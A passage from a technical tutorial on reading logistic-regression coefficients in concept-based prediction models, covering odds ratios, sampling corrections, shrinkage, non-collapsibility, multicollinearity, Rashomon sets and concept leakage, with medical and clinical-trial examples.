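|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 2.2% | 10.0% | 7.8 points | 4.6 |
| None | 4.7% | 19.8% | 15.0 points | 4.2 |
| Irregular network | 14.2% | 45.0% | 30.8 points | 3.2 |
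| Irregular network and regression structures | 28.9% | 66.8% | 37.9 points | 2.3 |

A small change in the log-odds changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor peaks at ¼ when p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Dividing a coefficient by 4 therefore gives an upper limit on how much a one-unit increase in the feature can add to the probability. For the veil, the limit is 40 percentage points, and the change in the last row is close to that.

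The table also shows why an odds ratio is not a risk ratio, which is one probability divided by another. "Five times as likely" is wrong for every row, and badly wrong for the last. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2018), in *Odds Ratios*, point out that an odds ratio of 2 can describe risks of 1% and 0.5%, of 50% and 33%, or of 80% and 67%. The two measures nearly agree when the outcome is rare and separate noticeably once the baseline risk exceeds about 10%. If p0 is the risk without the feature, then

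risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

Researchers often confuse odds ratios with risk ratios. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals*, checked 400 articles that used odds ratios. Only 94 put the size of an effect into words, and 54 of those got it wrong. One article reported that households with a member who had learned about chickens at a seminar were "8.3 times more likely" to know of a vaccine. But 78% of the other households knew of it, and 8.3 times 78% is about 650%, which is impossible. The risk ratio was about 1.24.

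Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, generally prefer to summarise a feature's effect on probability as an average over the sample. The modeller predicts each lesion's risk twice, once with the veil set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and averages the differences. If half the lesions had no other sign and half had only an irregular network, the veil would add 23 percentage points on average. A clinic with a different mix of lesions would get a different average from the same coefficients.

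### What each coefficient is relative to

A coefficient of +1.2 for an irregular network compares it with every case that scores 0, which here includes both a regular network and no network. A modeller could separate those two cases, but one level has to serve as the reference. If the reference is "no network", the coefficients might be −0.5 for a regular network and +0.9 for an irregular one. If it is "regular network", the same model would show +0.5 for no network and +1.4 for an irregular one. The predictions are identical because the intercept adjusts, but the irregular network looks more alarming in the second version. With a lasso penalty, the choice of reference also affects the predictions, because the penalty shrinks every other level towards it.

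The unit matters just as much. If age had a coefficient of 0.03 per year, its odds ratio would be 1.03, which looks negligible, but over 40 years the log-odds would rise by 1.2, as much as for an irregular network. Modellers who standardise features before fitting get coefficients per standard deviation, and they have to divide by the standard deviation to return to the original units. They should label a table of coefficients as standardised or unstandardised. Standardised coefficients are awkward for hard concepts, such as whether a lesion has a veil, because a feature that is either 0 or 1 can't change by one standard deviation.

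Soft scores cause a similar problem when they never reach 0 or 1. Suppose a similarity score for "blue-white veil" averages 0.35 in lesions without a veil and 0.60 in lesions with one. To give the same difference of 1.6 in the log-odds, the coefficient would have to be 6.4. Exponentiating it gives an odds ratio of about 600, but that is for a rise in score from 0 to 1, and the scores never cover that range. The odds ratio for a realistic change, such as from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the scores, is more useful. The intercept also becomes harder to interpret, because it is the log-odds for a lesion that scores 0 on every concept, and no lesion does.

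In a model with more than two classes, each coefficient compares one class with another. Suppose melanoma, ordinary mole and keratosis (a harmless growth) are equally likely without a veil. With keratosis as the baseline class, the veil has a coefficient of +2.0 for melanoma and +0.4 for ordinary mole. Adding a veil raises the probability of melanoma from 33% to 75% but lowers that of an ordinary mole from 33% to 15%, even though the coefficient for ordinary mole is positive. *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions* notes that a negative coefficient, similarly, doesn't necessarily mean that the probability of the class falls. Some models have no baseline class and give every class its own weights. Adding the same number to a concept's weight in every class of such a model changes no prediction, so only the differences between classes can be interpreted.

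The four-concept model also leaves out interactions. It gives the veil the same odds ratio whether or not the network is irregular. If the veil's true coefficient were 1.1 without an irregular network and 2.1 with one, the fitted coefficient would fall somewhere between them. A modeller can add the product of the two concepts as a fifth feature. In this example, the product's coefficient would be 1.0, and the veil's own coefficient would be 1.1 and would apply only to lesions without an irregular network.

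Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, describes an invented population in which an exposure doubles the risk of disease, from 20% to 40% in men and from 10% to 20% in women. The risk ratio is 2 for both sexes, but the odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, so a logistic regression would need an interaction term to fit these figures exactly. According to *Distributional interaction*, odds ratios can make an interaction appear in this way even when the risk of disease is below 5%.

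### Large coefficients and important concepts

The veil has the largest coefficient in the invented model, but it isn't necessarily the most important concept in every clinic, because a concept that almost always has the same value can't explain much of the difference between patients. In *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, a series of 481 small lesions in Brazil, only 8 (about 2%) had a blue-white veil, while 273 (57%) had an atypical, asymmetrical network.

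One simple measure of importance is the coefficient multiplied by the concept's standard deviation, which for a hard concept present in a share q of cases is √(q(1 − q)). With the Brazilian frequencies, the veil scores 1.6 × 0.13 = 0.20 and the irregular network 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.59. In the earlier series of 190 atypical lesions, 35% had a veil, so the same coefficient would give the veil a score of 0.76. For a patient who does have a veil, it contributes more to the prediction than any other sign, however rare it is in the clinic.

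### The intercept and the mix of cases

The intercept of −3.0 gives a risk of 4.7% to a lesion with none of the four signs. That figure is only right if the training sample had a realistic share of melanomas. Researchers studying a rare outcome often collect roughly equal numbers of people with and without it, which is called case-control sampling. If a case has a chance p1 of entering the sample and a non-case a chance p0, then

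log-odds in the sample = true log-odds + ln(p1/p0)

The added term is the same for every lesion, so it changes only the intercept. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits the basic idea to Prentice and Pyke in 1979, and notes that the logistic function is the only function linking the features to the probability that has this property.

Suppose 5% of lesions in the clinic are melanomas, so there are 19 harmless lesions for each melanoma. A modeller who trains on equal numbers of each has sampled melanomas at 19 times the rate of harmless lesions. This raises the fitted intercept by ln 19 ≈ 2.94, from −3.0 to about −0.06. Without a correction, the model would give a lesion with none of the signs a risk of 49%, and a lesion with only a veil a risk of 82% instead of the correct 19.8%. Subtracting 2.94 from the fitted intercept corrects both risks.

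Some modellers create this problem by balancing their data before training. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested three ways of balancing data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. On new patients, the log-odds from models trained on balanced data were too high by 1.32 to 1.50 on average, close to the 1.44 that the formula predicts. Balancing made the probabilities worse without improving the AUC, which was between 0.79 and 0.80 either way. Lowering the threshold for calling a tumour high-risk caught about as many cancers as balancing did.

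Discarding non-cases can still make sense when there are millions of them and computing time is limited. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that fitting the model to the reduced data and then correcting the intercept gives more precise estimates than weighting the remaining non-cases to stand in for the discarded ones.

The correction works only if selection depended on the outcome alone. In the sample behind Argenziano's checklist, 29% of the lesions were melanomas, and subtracting 2.05 would adjust an intercept from that sample to a prevalence of 5%. But the other lesions were atypical, so they probably had more suspicious signs than ordinary moles. Odds ratios from such a sample may therefore be too low for a general screening programme, and changing the intercept can't correct them.

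### Shrinkage

A penalty shrinks coefficients, which pulls odds ratios towards 1. If the invented model was fitted with a penalty, the veil coefficient of 1.6 might have been 2.2 without it, which would make the odds ratio 9 instead of 5. To estimate how strongly a sign is associated with melanoma, the modeller can refit the model on the chosen concepts without a penalty, preferably using new data.

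A coefficient of zero is even easier to misread. The Brazilian series contained 123 melanomas. Half of the 8 lesions with a veil were melanomas, which gives the veil an odds ratio of about 3.0. The atypical network had an odds ratio of only 1.4. Whether the lasso keeps a concept depends on how much the first small step away from zero improves the fit. If the concept is the only one in the model, that improvement per unit is the share of lesions with both the sign and melanoma, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated:

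- veil: 4/481 − (8/481 × 123/481) = 0.004
- network: 77/481 − (273/481 × 123/481) = 0.015

With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the lasso would keep the network and drop the veil, even though the veil has the stronger association. Standardising the features first divides each figure by the concept's standard deviation, which gives 0.032 for the veil and 0.030 for the network, so the two would enter at almost the same penalty. Dropping the veil isn't unreasonable with so few examples, since the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.7 to 12. But a coefficient of zero would not mean that a veil is harmless.

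### Confidence intervals after selection

That interval assumes that someone decided to study the veil before looking at the data. Usually the same data also determine which concepts are in the model, and then the ordinary formula doesn't give a valid interval.

Suppose a language model proposes 200 concepts, none of which is related to the outcome. The modeller calculates a 95% interval for each and keeps the concepts whose intervals exclude zero. About ten will pass by chance. Every interval in the published table will then miss the true value of zero, although about 95% of the original 200 contained it. The lasso selects concepts differently, but it also favours those whose associations happen to be exaggerated in the sample. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) explains that the usual coverage guarantee requires a method that does not depend on choices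 based on the data, and that selection changes the distribution of the estimates.

The easiest remedy is to choose the concepts on one part of the data and calculate the intervals on the rest, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step. Another is to widen the intervals until they hold for every model that the procedure could have selected. *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (2025) warns that these intervals can be far too wide, and instead adapts a more targeted method to logistic regression. This method considers how the estimate would vary among only those datasets that would have led to the same selection. *Spacing Test for Fused Lasso* (2025) explains that this is feasible for the lasso in linear regression because the outcomes that lead to a given set of features, with given signs, satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The interval is then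 calculated from a distribution cut off at the limits set by those inequalities.

These methods require an explicit selection rule. They can't account for a modeller rewording a few questions after seeing the first results, so a fresh test sample is safer for concept models.

### Non-collapsibility

Even with unlimited data and no penalty, a coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are at low risk and half at high risk, with log-odds of −2 and +2 without a veil. A veil is equally common in both groups and adds 1.5 to the log-odds in each.

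| Patients | Risk without veil | Risk with veil | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk half | 11.9% | 37.8% | 1.5 |
| High-risk half | 88.1% | 97.1% | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 50.0% | 67.4% | 0.73 |

A model that includes the risk group has a veil coefficient of 1.5. If the modeller leaves out the risk group, the coefficient falls to 0.73 and the odds ratio from 4.5 to 2.1. The veil is equally common in both groups, so there is no confounding. Both coefficients are correct, but the first is for comparing patients within the same risk group, and the second is for comparing patients whose risk group is unknown.

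Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because averaging probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives a different result from averaging the log-odds. Differences in probability don't have this problem. The veil adds 25.8 points in the low-risk half and 9.0 in the high-risk half, which average to the 17.4 points seen in everyone. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) works through the same calculation and finds that the coefficient shrinks more as the groups' baseline risks move further apart. In a small example in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021), an odds ratio of 9 in each of two groups becomes 5.4 when they are combined. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give a more extreme example, in which an odds ratio of 10 falls to about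 1.6.

Norton and Dowd describe the effect in terms of a hidden continuous score behind each yes-or-no outcome. A logistic regression can measure a feature's effect on that score only relative to the variation the model leaves unexplained. When a modeller adds a useful feature, less variation remains unexplained, and the coefficients of the existing features grow, even if those features are unrelated to the new one. If the features are correlated, a coefficient can shrink instead. Norton and colleagues cite a study of payments from industry to doctors, in which the odds ratio for men compared with women fell from 1.39 to 1.28 after adjustment for specialty and other factors.

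This makes a common test for confounding unreliable. Many researchers add a variable to the model and call it a confounder if the coefficient of interest changes by more than 10%. In the veil example, the coefficient doubles without any confounding. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues simulated 1,372 combinations of sample size and effect strength in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (2021), and found that the rule could overstate or understate the true confounding. They recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose confounders when designing the study.

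Non-collapsibility matters more in practice when the outcome is common. It is a serious concern for an outcome that happens to half of the patients, but a minor one in a screening programme for a rare cancer. Pearce argues that most published examples are extreme. In his invented group, where 22.5% of people develop the disease, the odds ratio moves only from 2.43 to 2.50 after adjustment for sex. In the veil example, if both groups' log-odds were lower by 5, the average risk without a veil would be 2.4%, and leaving out the risk group would reduce the coefficient only from 1.5 to 1.42.

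Coefficients from models with different features are not directly comparable. If a veil has a coefficient of 1.2 in a five-concept model and 1.6 in a fifty-concept one, the larger coefficient doesn't mean that veils are more dangerous. Two hospitals that want to compare their models should run them on the same patients and compare the predicted risks.

### Coefficients and differences in outcome rate

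A simpler way to describe a concept is to count outcomes with and without it. *SAE-Audit* reports both coefficients and these counts. Its regression uses named autoencoder features as concepts to predict clinical trial outcomes from protocols, the documents that set out how each trial will run. A name is kept only if a second language model, given only the name, can pick out the passages where the feature is active. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed. Fitted to 6,000 past trials, the regression kept 162 concepts for predicting whether a trial would stop early, 186 for its duration, 222 for serious adverse events and 155 for patients dropping out.

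For each concept that the regression kept, the system also calculates

Δ = P(outcome when the concept is present) − P(outcome overall)

Anyone can check Δ by counting, and it stays the same when the modeller adds or removes other concepts. But it isn't adjusted for those concepts. Protocols that require a biopsy also tend to have other features of cancer trials, and each feature gets its own Δ for what may be the same underlying difference, so adding up the Δs would count shared information several times. A coefficient compares protocols that match on all the other concepts, so its sign can be the opposite of Δ's. Coefficients can be added up to give the model's prediction.

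Δ is also small for common concepts, because the overall rate already includes the trials that have them. It equals the difference in outcome rate between trials with and without the concept, multiplied by the share of trials without it. For trial completion, the concept with the largest coefficient is "mentions specific drug names or drug classes", which multiplies the odds of early termination by 0.65 and appears in 78% of test protocols. Even if the rates with and without it differed by 20 percentage points, its Δ would be only 4.4 points, which the system would describe as "only slightly more often".

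The simpler numbers still helped a reader, in this case another language model. DeepSeek-v4-flash alone predicted trial completion with a balanced accuracy of 61.0%, where 50% is chance. It reached 71.2% when it also received the names of the concepts in each protocol, the direction and strength of each Δ, and a summary of how similar trials had ended. The regression itself scored 65.2%. The names alone didn't help, and reversing the directions made the model's answers worse than before. The ten-point gain is probably slightly overstated, because the best setup for each task was chosen on the same 250 protocols used for scoring. With a single setup for all five tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points.

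### Can anyone read 200 concepts?

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants became slower and less accurate at recognising concepts as the list grew. Given a choice of lengths, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. *Clarity* (2026) showed participants at most 70 concepts at a time to avoid overwhelming them, but some models still showed such a mixture of supporting and opposing concepts that their classifications looked arbitrary.

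A single prediction is easier to read than the whole model, because most concepts are absent from any one case. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) measures this with the Number of Contributing Concepts, the average number of concepts needed to account for a chosen share of the total absolute contribution to a decision. A model with 200 concepts could do well on this measure if a few of them made most of the contribution in each case.

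In *SAE-Audit*, the five largest contributions account for only 38% of the weight in an average trial-completion prediction. Weight is also spread out across the model as a whole, where the top 20 of the 162 concepts account for 40% of the total. About 15% of the concept names are near-duplicates. For example, "Mentions specific drug names or drug combinations" has a factor of 0.80, and a nearly identical concept in the same top ten has a factor of 0.65. A protocol with both has its odds multiplied by 0.52, so neither factor alone gives the combined effect.

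Replacing the hard values with continuous ones makes the problem worse. The continuous model was more accurate, averaging 73.4% over five tasks against 68.7% for the model with hard values, but its five largest contributions made up only 2–3% of a prediction.

Users may not notice what a short list of concepts leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sparsity made little difference to how reasonable people considered a model's explanations, though the team had expected sparse models to do better. The top five concepts were often similar in sparse and dense models, but they often explained 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model and only a few percent in the dense one.

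A short list of concepts can mislead, as one protocol in *SAE-Audit*, for a study of rectal cancer, shows. The model detected 35 of its concepts in the text, and the explanation lists the five with the largest weights. Two of them each multiply the odds of early termination by 1.25, and the other three multiply the odds by 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78. Together the five give odds of 0.55, or a 36% chance of stopping early. The other 30 concepts, which appear only as a combined factor of 1.92, raise the odds to 1.06 and the probability to 52%. The model correctly predicted early termination, even though the five listed concepts together made it less likely.

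## Why coefficients change between equally good models

Near-duplicate concepts, like the two about drug names in the clinical trial model, are common in concept lists and make coefficients unstable. Suppose a language model proposes two questions for predicting hospital readmission, "Has the patient ever smoked?" and "Does the patient have a history of tobacco use?" In an invented sample of 1,000 patients, the answer to each question is yes for half the patients, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.95. They differ for only 24 patients, perhaps because a few chewed tobacco or the language model misread a note. The table shows how much two different models add to the log-odds of readmission.

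| Answers | Patients | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Coefficients 1.6 and −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 488 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Only "ever smoked" | 12 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Only "tobacco use" | 12 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| No to both | 488 | 0 | 0 |

The models give identical predictions for 976 patients, so their accuracy is almost the same. Only data from the other 24 patients can help estimate how the joint effect of 1.0 divides between the two concepts. If a tenth of all patients are readmitted, about two of those 24 will be. If chance puts two or three more readmissions in one group of 12 than in the other, true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 can be estimated as roughly 1.6 and −0.6.

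This problem is called multicollinearity, and the variance inflation factor (VIF) measures it:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of a concept's variance that a linear regression on the model's other concepts can explain. With two concepts, it is the square of their correlation, 0.9025, so the VIF is 10.3. Each coefficient's variance is about ten times what it would be if the concepts were unrelated, and its standard error is 3.2 times as large. These figures are exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. In the example, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.7 instead of about 0.2, while the standard error of their sum stays at about 0.2.

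The two models are interchangeable only while the concepts occur together. If another hospital's notes use a template that records a tobacco history for nearly everyone, many more patients will have only the second concept, and the models will give those patients different predictions.

### Sign flips and suppression

A negative coefficient for a danger sign isn't always the result of chance. In a linear regression on two standardised concepts with correlation r, the second coefficient is

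b2 = (r2 − r × r1) / (1 − r²)

where r1 and r2 are the correlations of the two concepts with the outcome. The coefficient is negative whenever r2 is less than r times r1. With r1 = 0.40, r2 = 0.36 and r = 0.95, the coefficients are 0.59 and −0.21, although both concepts go with a higher risk. More data would not change this.

Patients who are trying to quit smoking may have more lung disease than patients in general, because they all smoke, but less than other smokers. In a model that also contains "smokes", the coefficient for "is trying to quit" compares them with other smokers, so it can be negative.

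A concept can get a nonzero coefficient even if it isn't associated with the outcome. Suppose blurry photographs raise an extractor's score for "irregular border", but blur is uncorrelated with melanoma. If the border score has a correlation of 0.4 with melanoma and 0.5 with blur, a linear regression gives the border a coefficient of 0.53 and blur −0.27. The negative coefficient corrects for the part of the border score that comes from blur, which raises the share of variance explained from 16% to 21%. Statisticians call this suppression, and it means that deleting "blurry" because it is medically irrelevant would make the model worse.

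### Small eigenvalues

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, traced both unstable and oscillating weights to the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of features. Each eigenvector of this matrix defines a weighted combination of the features, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that combination across cases. For two standardised features with correlation r, the combinations are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = 0.95 the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05. The difference hardly varies because the two features nearly always rise and fall together.

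The fitted weights are

w = Σ (1/λk)(uk · R)uk

where λk is an eigenvalue, uk its eigenvector and R the list of each feature's correlation with the outcome. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any association between the outcome and the difference by 20. That pushes one weight up and the other down. The error hardly reacts, because moving the weights in this direction costs 39 times less than moving them the same distance in the direction of the sum. Sharma and colleagues call such directions soft modes.

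They tested this on two physics datasets, one of which uses 81 features of a material to predict the temperature at which it becomes a superconductor. With ten materials per feature, the weights varied so much across 500 resamples that their standard deviations were often as large as the weights. With 200 per feature, the weights were much more stable, and the model explained about 74% of the variance in both training and test data, so it was not overfitting. But similar features, such as the mean and geometric mean of the atomic mass, still had weights with opposite signs, even though these two carry nearly the same information and their correlations with the outcome have the same sign. One of the largest weights belonged to a measure of atomic radius with a variance inflation factor (VIF) of around 10,000, which means the other features could predict it almost perfectly.

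The analysis covers only linear regression, but logistic regression behaves similarly. Near its minimum, the curvature of the logistic loss is given by a similar matrix, which weights each case by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. If two concepts rarely differ, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount still barely changes the loss. The weights are small when the outcome is rare, so the same number of patients determines the coefficients less precisely. The exact formulas for the weights and the VIF don't carry over, because p changes with the coefficients. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that the set of logistic coefficients with nearly the lowest loss is convex but has no closed formula, and approximates it with an ellipsoid. Because the set is convex, any average of two good models on the same concepts is also good. The data therefore give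 little reason to prefer any model on the line between the coefficient pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (1.6, −0.6).

### Why the lasso drops a synonym at random

Penalties do distinguish between these models:

| Coefficients | L1 penalty (lasso) | L2 penalty (ridge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 and −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.92 |

Ridge and L1 penalties both discourage giving two nearly identical concepts coefficients of opposite sign. Ridge also favours splitting the weight equally between them, but the L1 penalty is the same for every split without a negative coefficient, so tiny differences in fit decide which concept the lasso keeps. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved a version of this for linear regression. When two features are equally good, slightly noisy measurements of an important hidden variable, the lasso tends to pick either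 one with equal probability. It then adds an unrelated useful feature before the other measurement.

Language models produce many pairs of closely correlated questions, like the smoking questions that BC-LLM could not choose between. Feng and colleagues' 95% limit on matching answers removes only the closest duplicates. If two questions each get a yes for half the patients and their answers match in 95% of cases, their correlation is 0.9, which gives a VIF of about 5.

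The lasso might keep "history of tobacco use" and drop "ever smoked" on one sample, but keep "ever smoked" on another. A reader who sees only the first model might wrongly conclude that smoking doesn't matter.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this kind of multiplicity the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his description of "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best one's, for example

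loss ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss

With ε = 0.1, a model belongs to the set if its loss is at most 10% above the minimum.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) presents a search that can list every combination of up to k features that meets this condition, or the best thousand if there are too many. The paper tests it on artificial data with 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and only ten affected the outcome. Most of the features that appeared often in the good models were among these ten, but feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, which did affect the outcome. Even a search that proves its model has the lowest loss can therefore choose the wrong one of two highly correlated features.

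With images, the extractor can vary too. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the BC-LLM group) trained ten models at once and rewarded them for giving different concept values. Each model had to stay within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both task and concept accuracy. For skin lesions, the models' lists of their ten most important concepts contained 57 different concepts in total, whereas identical lists would have contained ten. In another dataset, one model recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied partly on their chewing teeth and small size. Because the training rewarded such differences, these results show how far good models can disagree, not how much they usually do.

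A table of coefficients shows exactly how its own model reaches a prediction, but it is only one possible explanation of the outcome if other models fit equally well with different concepts. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a credit example in which a variable measuring a borrower's revolving debt is very important to a logistic regression but not to another model with similar performance. The reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could therefore depend on which model it happened to fit.

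The same paper argues that having many good models is mostly an advantage, because a large Rashomon set probably includes a simple one. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set and is centred on a complex model therefore contains a simple model too. A larger set has room for more of these balls without overlap, so it is likely to contain more simple models. The assumption is the weak point, because if the concept list lacks something that an opaque network can detect in the image, there may be no concept model close to that network.

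Where the argument holds, the modeller can choose among the good models for other reasons, such as coefficient signs that doctors accept. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) cites evidence that Rashomon sets of small decision trees contain models that do as well on fairness, robustness or stability as models trained directly for those goals. In a test on face photographs, Feng, Zhang and colleagues compared how often their ten models identified true cases in different groups of people. The gap between groups ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points, though the models had similar accuracy. They say that choosing the fairer model improves fairness without sacrificing accuracy, but the lowest of ten measured gaps is partly luck and should be measured again on new data. They also warn that developers could pick whichever model suits them. They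 recommend fixing the criteria in advance and reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

In FasterRisk, Liu and colleagues usually let the loss rise by up to 30% when they swap one feature for another. That is a generous definition of "equally good", so users should compare the resulting risk scores on test data before treating them as interchangeable.

### Checks and remedies

The easiest check is to look for highly correlated pairs in the correlation matrix. The share of matching answers is a poor substitute, since two unrelated concepts that each occur in 2% of patients match 96% of the time. But the matrix only compares pairs, so it can miss dependencies among three or more concepts. Suppose 20% of patients smoke, 30% used to and 50% never have. No two of the concepts "smokes", "used to smoke" and "has ever smoked" have a correlation above 0.66, yet the third is exactly the sum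 of the other two, so the model has no unique coefficients.

The VIF detects this case because it compares each concept with all the others together. A common rule treats a value above 10 as severe. However, the VIF doesn't show which concepts overlap, and it doesn't account for sample size. Having ten times as many patients would offset the effect of a VIF of 10 on the standard error. Another diagnostic is the condition number, which compares the directions in which the features vary most and least. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a condition number of 7.9, below the usual warning level of 30, for a four-feature logistic regression that predicts misalignment in AI models from their training data. Adding a light ridge penalty didn't change any coefficient's sign or the features' order of importance, which is more direct evidence that the coefficients are stable.

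To see how stable the selection is, the modeller can draw many bootstrap samples (random samples of the cases with replacement) and repeat the whole selection on each. A concept selected in 95% of the fits is a safer choice than one selected in 30%. This rule fails for near-synonyms because the lasso may choose different ones in different samples. If ten are equally good, it may choose each in only a tenth of the samples. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 cases with ten noisy measurements of one important variable, ten weaker signals and 80 irrelevant features, using random halves of the data instead of bootstrap samples. Any of the ten measurements would have predicted better than any of the other 90 features, but the lasso selected them less often than many of the weaker signals.

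Bootstrapping can also understate how many equally good models exist, because each sample yields only its own best model. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) found that coefficients from logistic regressions fitted to many subsets of the data could be too similar to show the true shape of the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

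Refitting an ordinary logistic regression with new random seeds changes the coefficients only if the seeds affect the extractor, the language model's answers or the cross-validation split. With fixed concept values and a fixed penalty, the fit is the same every time. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that other equally good models would agree. In the skin-lesion test, the combined top-ten list for conventional models trained from different seeds had 36 concepts, compared with 57 for the models trained to differ.

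Once the checks have found a group of near-synonyms, the modeller can merge them. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to flag concepts that mean nearly the same, such as "Fisheries" and "Fishing", or that fall within another, such as "Tax incentives" within "Tax law". Concepts with different meanings can also occur together, so comparing meanings isn't enough. Faletto and Bien group features by correlation, count how often the lasso selects any member of a group, and replace each important group with a weighted average of its members. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the separate measurements, so it can improve prediction. But merging also loses detail. For example, a merged "smoking" concept can't show whether current smokers have a higher risk than former smokers, which a doctor might need to know.

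Another option is to keep the original concepts and make the lasso's choice more consistent. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) gives each feature its own penalty weight, based on a ranking of predictive power that takes correlations into account. Choosing the same synonym each time makes the model easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that the discarded synonym is unimportant.

A ridge penalty keeps all the synonyms and pulls their coefficients together. The next table shows its effect on a linear regression with two standardised concepts, which have a correlation of 0.95 and unpenalised coefficients of 1.6 and −0.6. In the formula for the weights, the penalty α changes each 1/λk to 1/(λk + α).

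| Ridge penalty α | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 and −0.60 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 and −0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 and 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.38 and 0.28 |

Sharma and colleagues found that penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 were enough to bring the VIF below 10 in all their datasets, and that predictions got worse only above about 0.1. But the second coefficient in the table changes sign within that range, so a modeller who chooses the penalty α for accuracy also chooses the sign without meaning to. The positive sign may also be wrong. *Random lasso* (2011) argues that ridge penalties force the coefficients of correlated features toward each other even when their true effects differ in size or sign, as they do in suppression.

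The elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, tends to select correlated features as a group, according to *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019). This makes the list of concepts more stable but longer. Principal component analysis removes the correlation by replacing the features with a few uncorrelated combinations of them, but those combinations lack the names that made the model readable.

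The remaining option is to leave the model alone and report the joint effect. In the smoking example, the modeller would write that patients with both concepts have log-odds 1.0 higher than patients with neither, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5, and that the data don't show how much each concept contributes. The modeller then makes no claim about patients who have only one of the concepts. Methods that give every concept a separate share need a rule for assigning the part the concepts have in common. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents ICON, a method for auditing neural networks that gives the shared part to the strongest contributor. This rule is a convention, and another rule would produce different shares from the same data.

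A fuller report would also describe the other good models. Liu and Lodi suggest listing how many of them include each feature, how often the feature's coefficient is positive or negative, and the coefficient's range. For "history of tobacco use", the coefficient might range from −0.6 to 1.6, which a reader couldn't tell from a single model with a coefficient of 0.5.

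## When a concept's value does not match its name

A coefficient describes the numbers that the regression received. It describes a named concept, such as smoking or an irregular border, only if the concept extractor's values match that concept. A value can fail to match because it contains information beyond the named concept (concept leakage) or because it is wrong (extraction error). In both cases the regression's arithmetic is correct, but the labels in the coefficient table don't accurately describe the values.

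### How a score carries extra information

Suppose a model has to distinguish a blue-breasted bird species from a red-breasted one. One of its soft concepts is "grey breast", which neither species has. But the extractor partly confuses blue with grey, so it gives blue breasts a score of about 0.2 and red ones about 0.02. A logistic regression can separate the species by giving "grey breast" a coefficient of 20. The difference of 0.18 adds 3.6 to the log-odds of the blue species, which multiplies its odds by about 37. A reader of the coefficient table would wrongly conclude that this species has a grey breast. With hard concepts, both birds would score 0, so the feature could not separate them.

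*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a real case from the CUB photographs. The extractor was less than 70% confident that red-bellied woodpeckers have a solid breast pattern, but more than 70% confident for the vast majority of red-headed woodpeckers. The paper suggests that the orange dots often visible on the red-bellied birds lower their scores. A model could use this difference in confidence to separate the two species, which it had previously confused.

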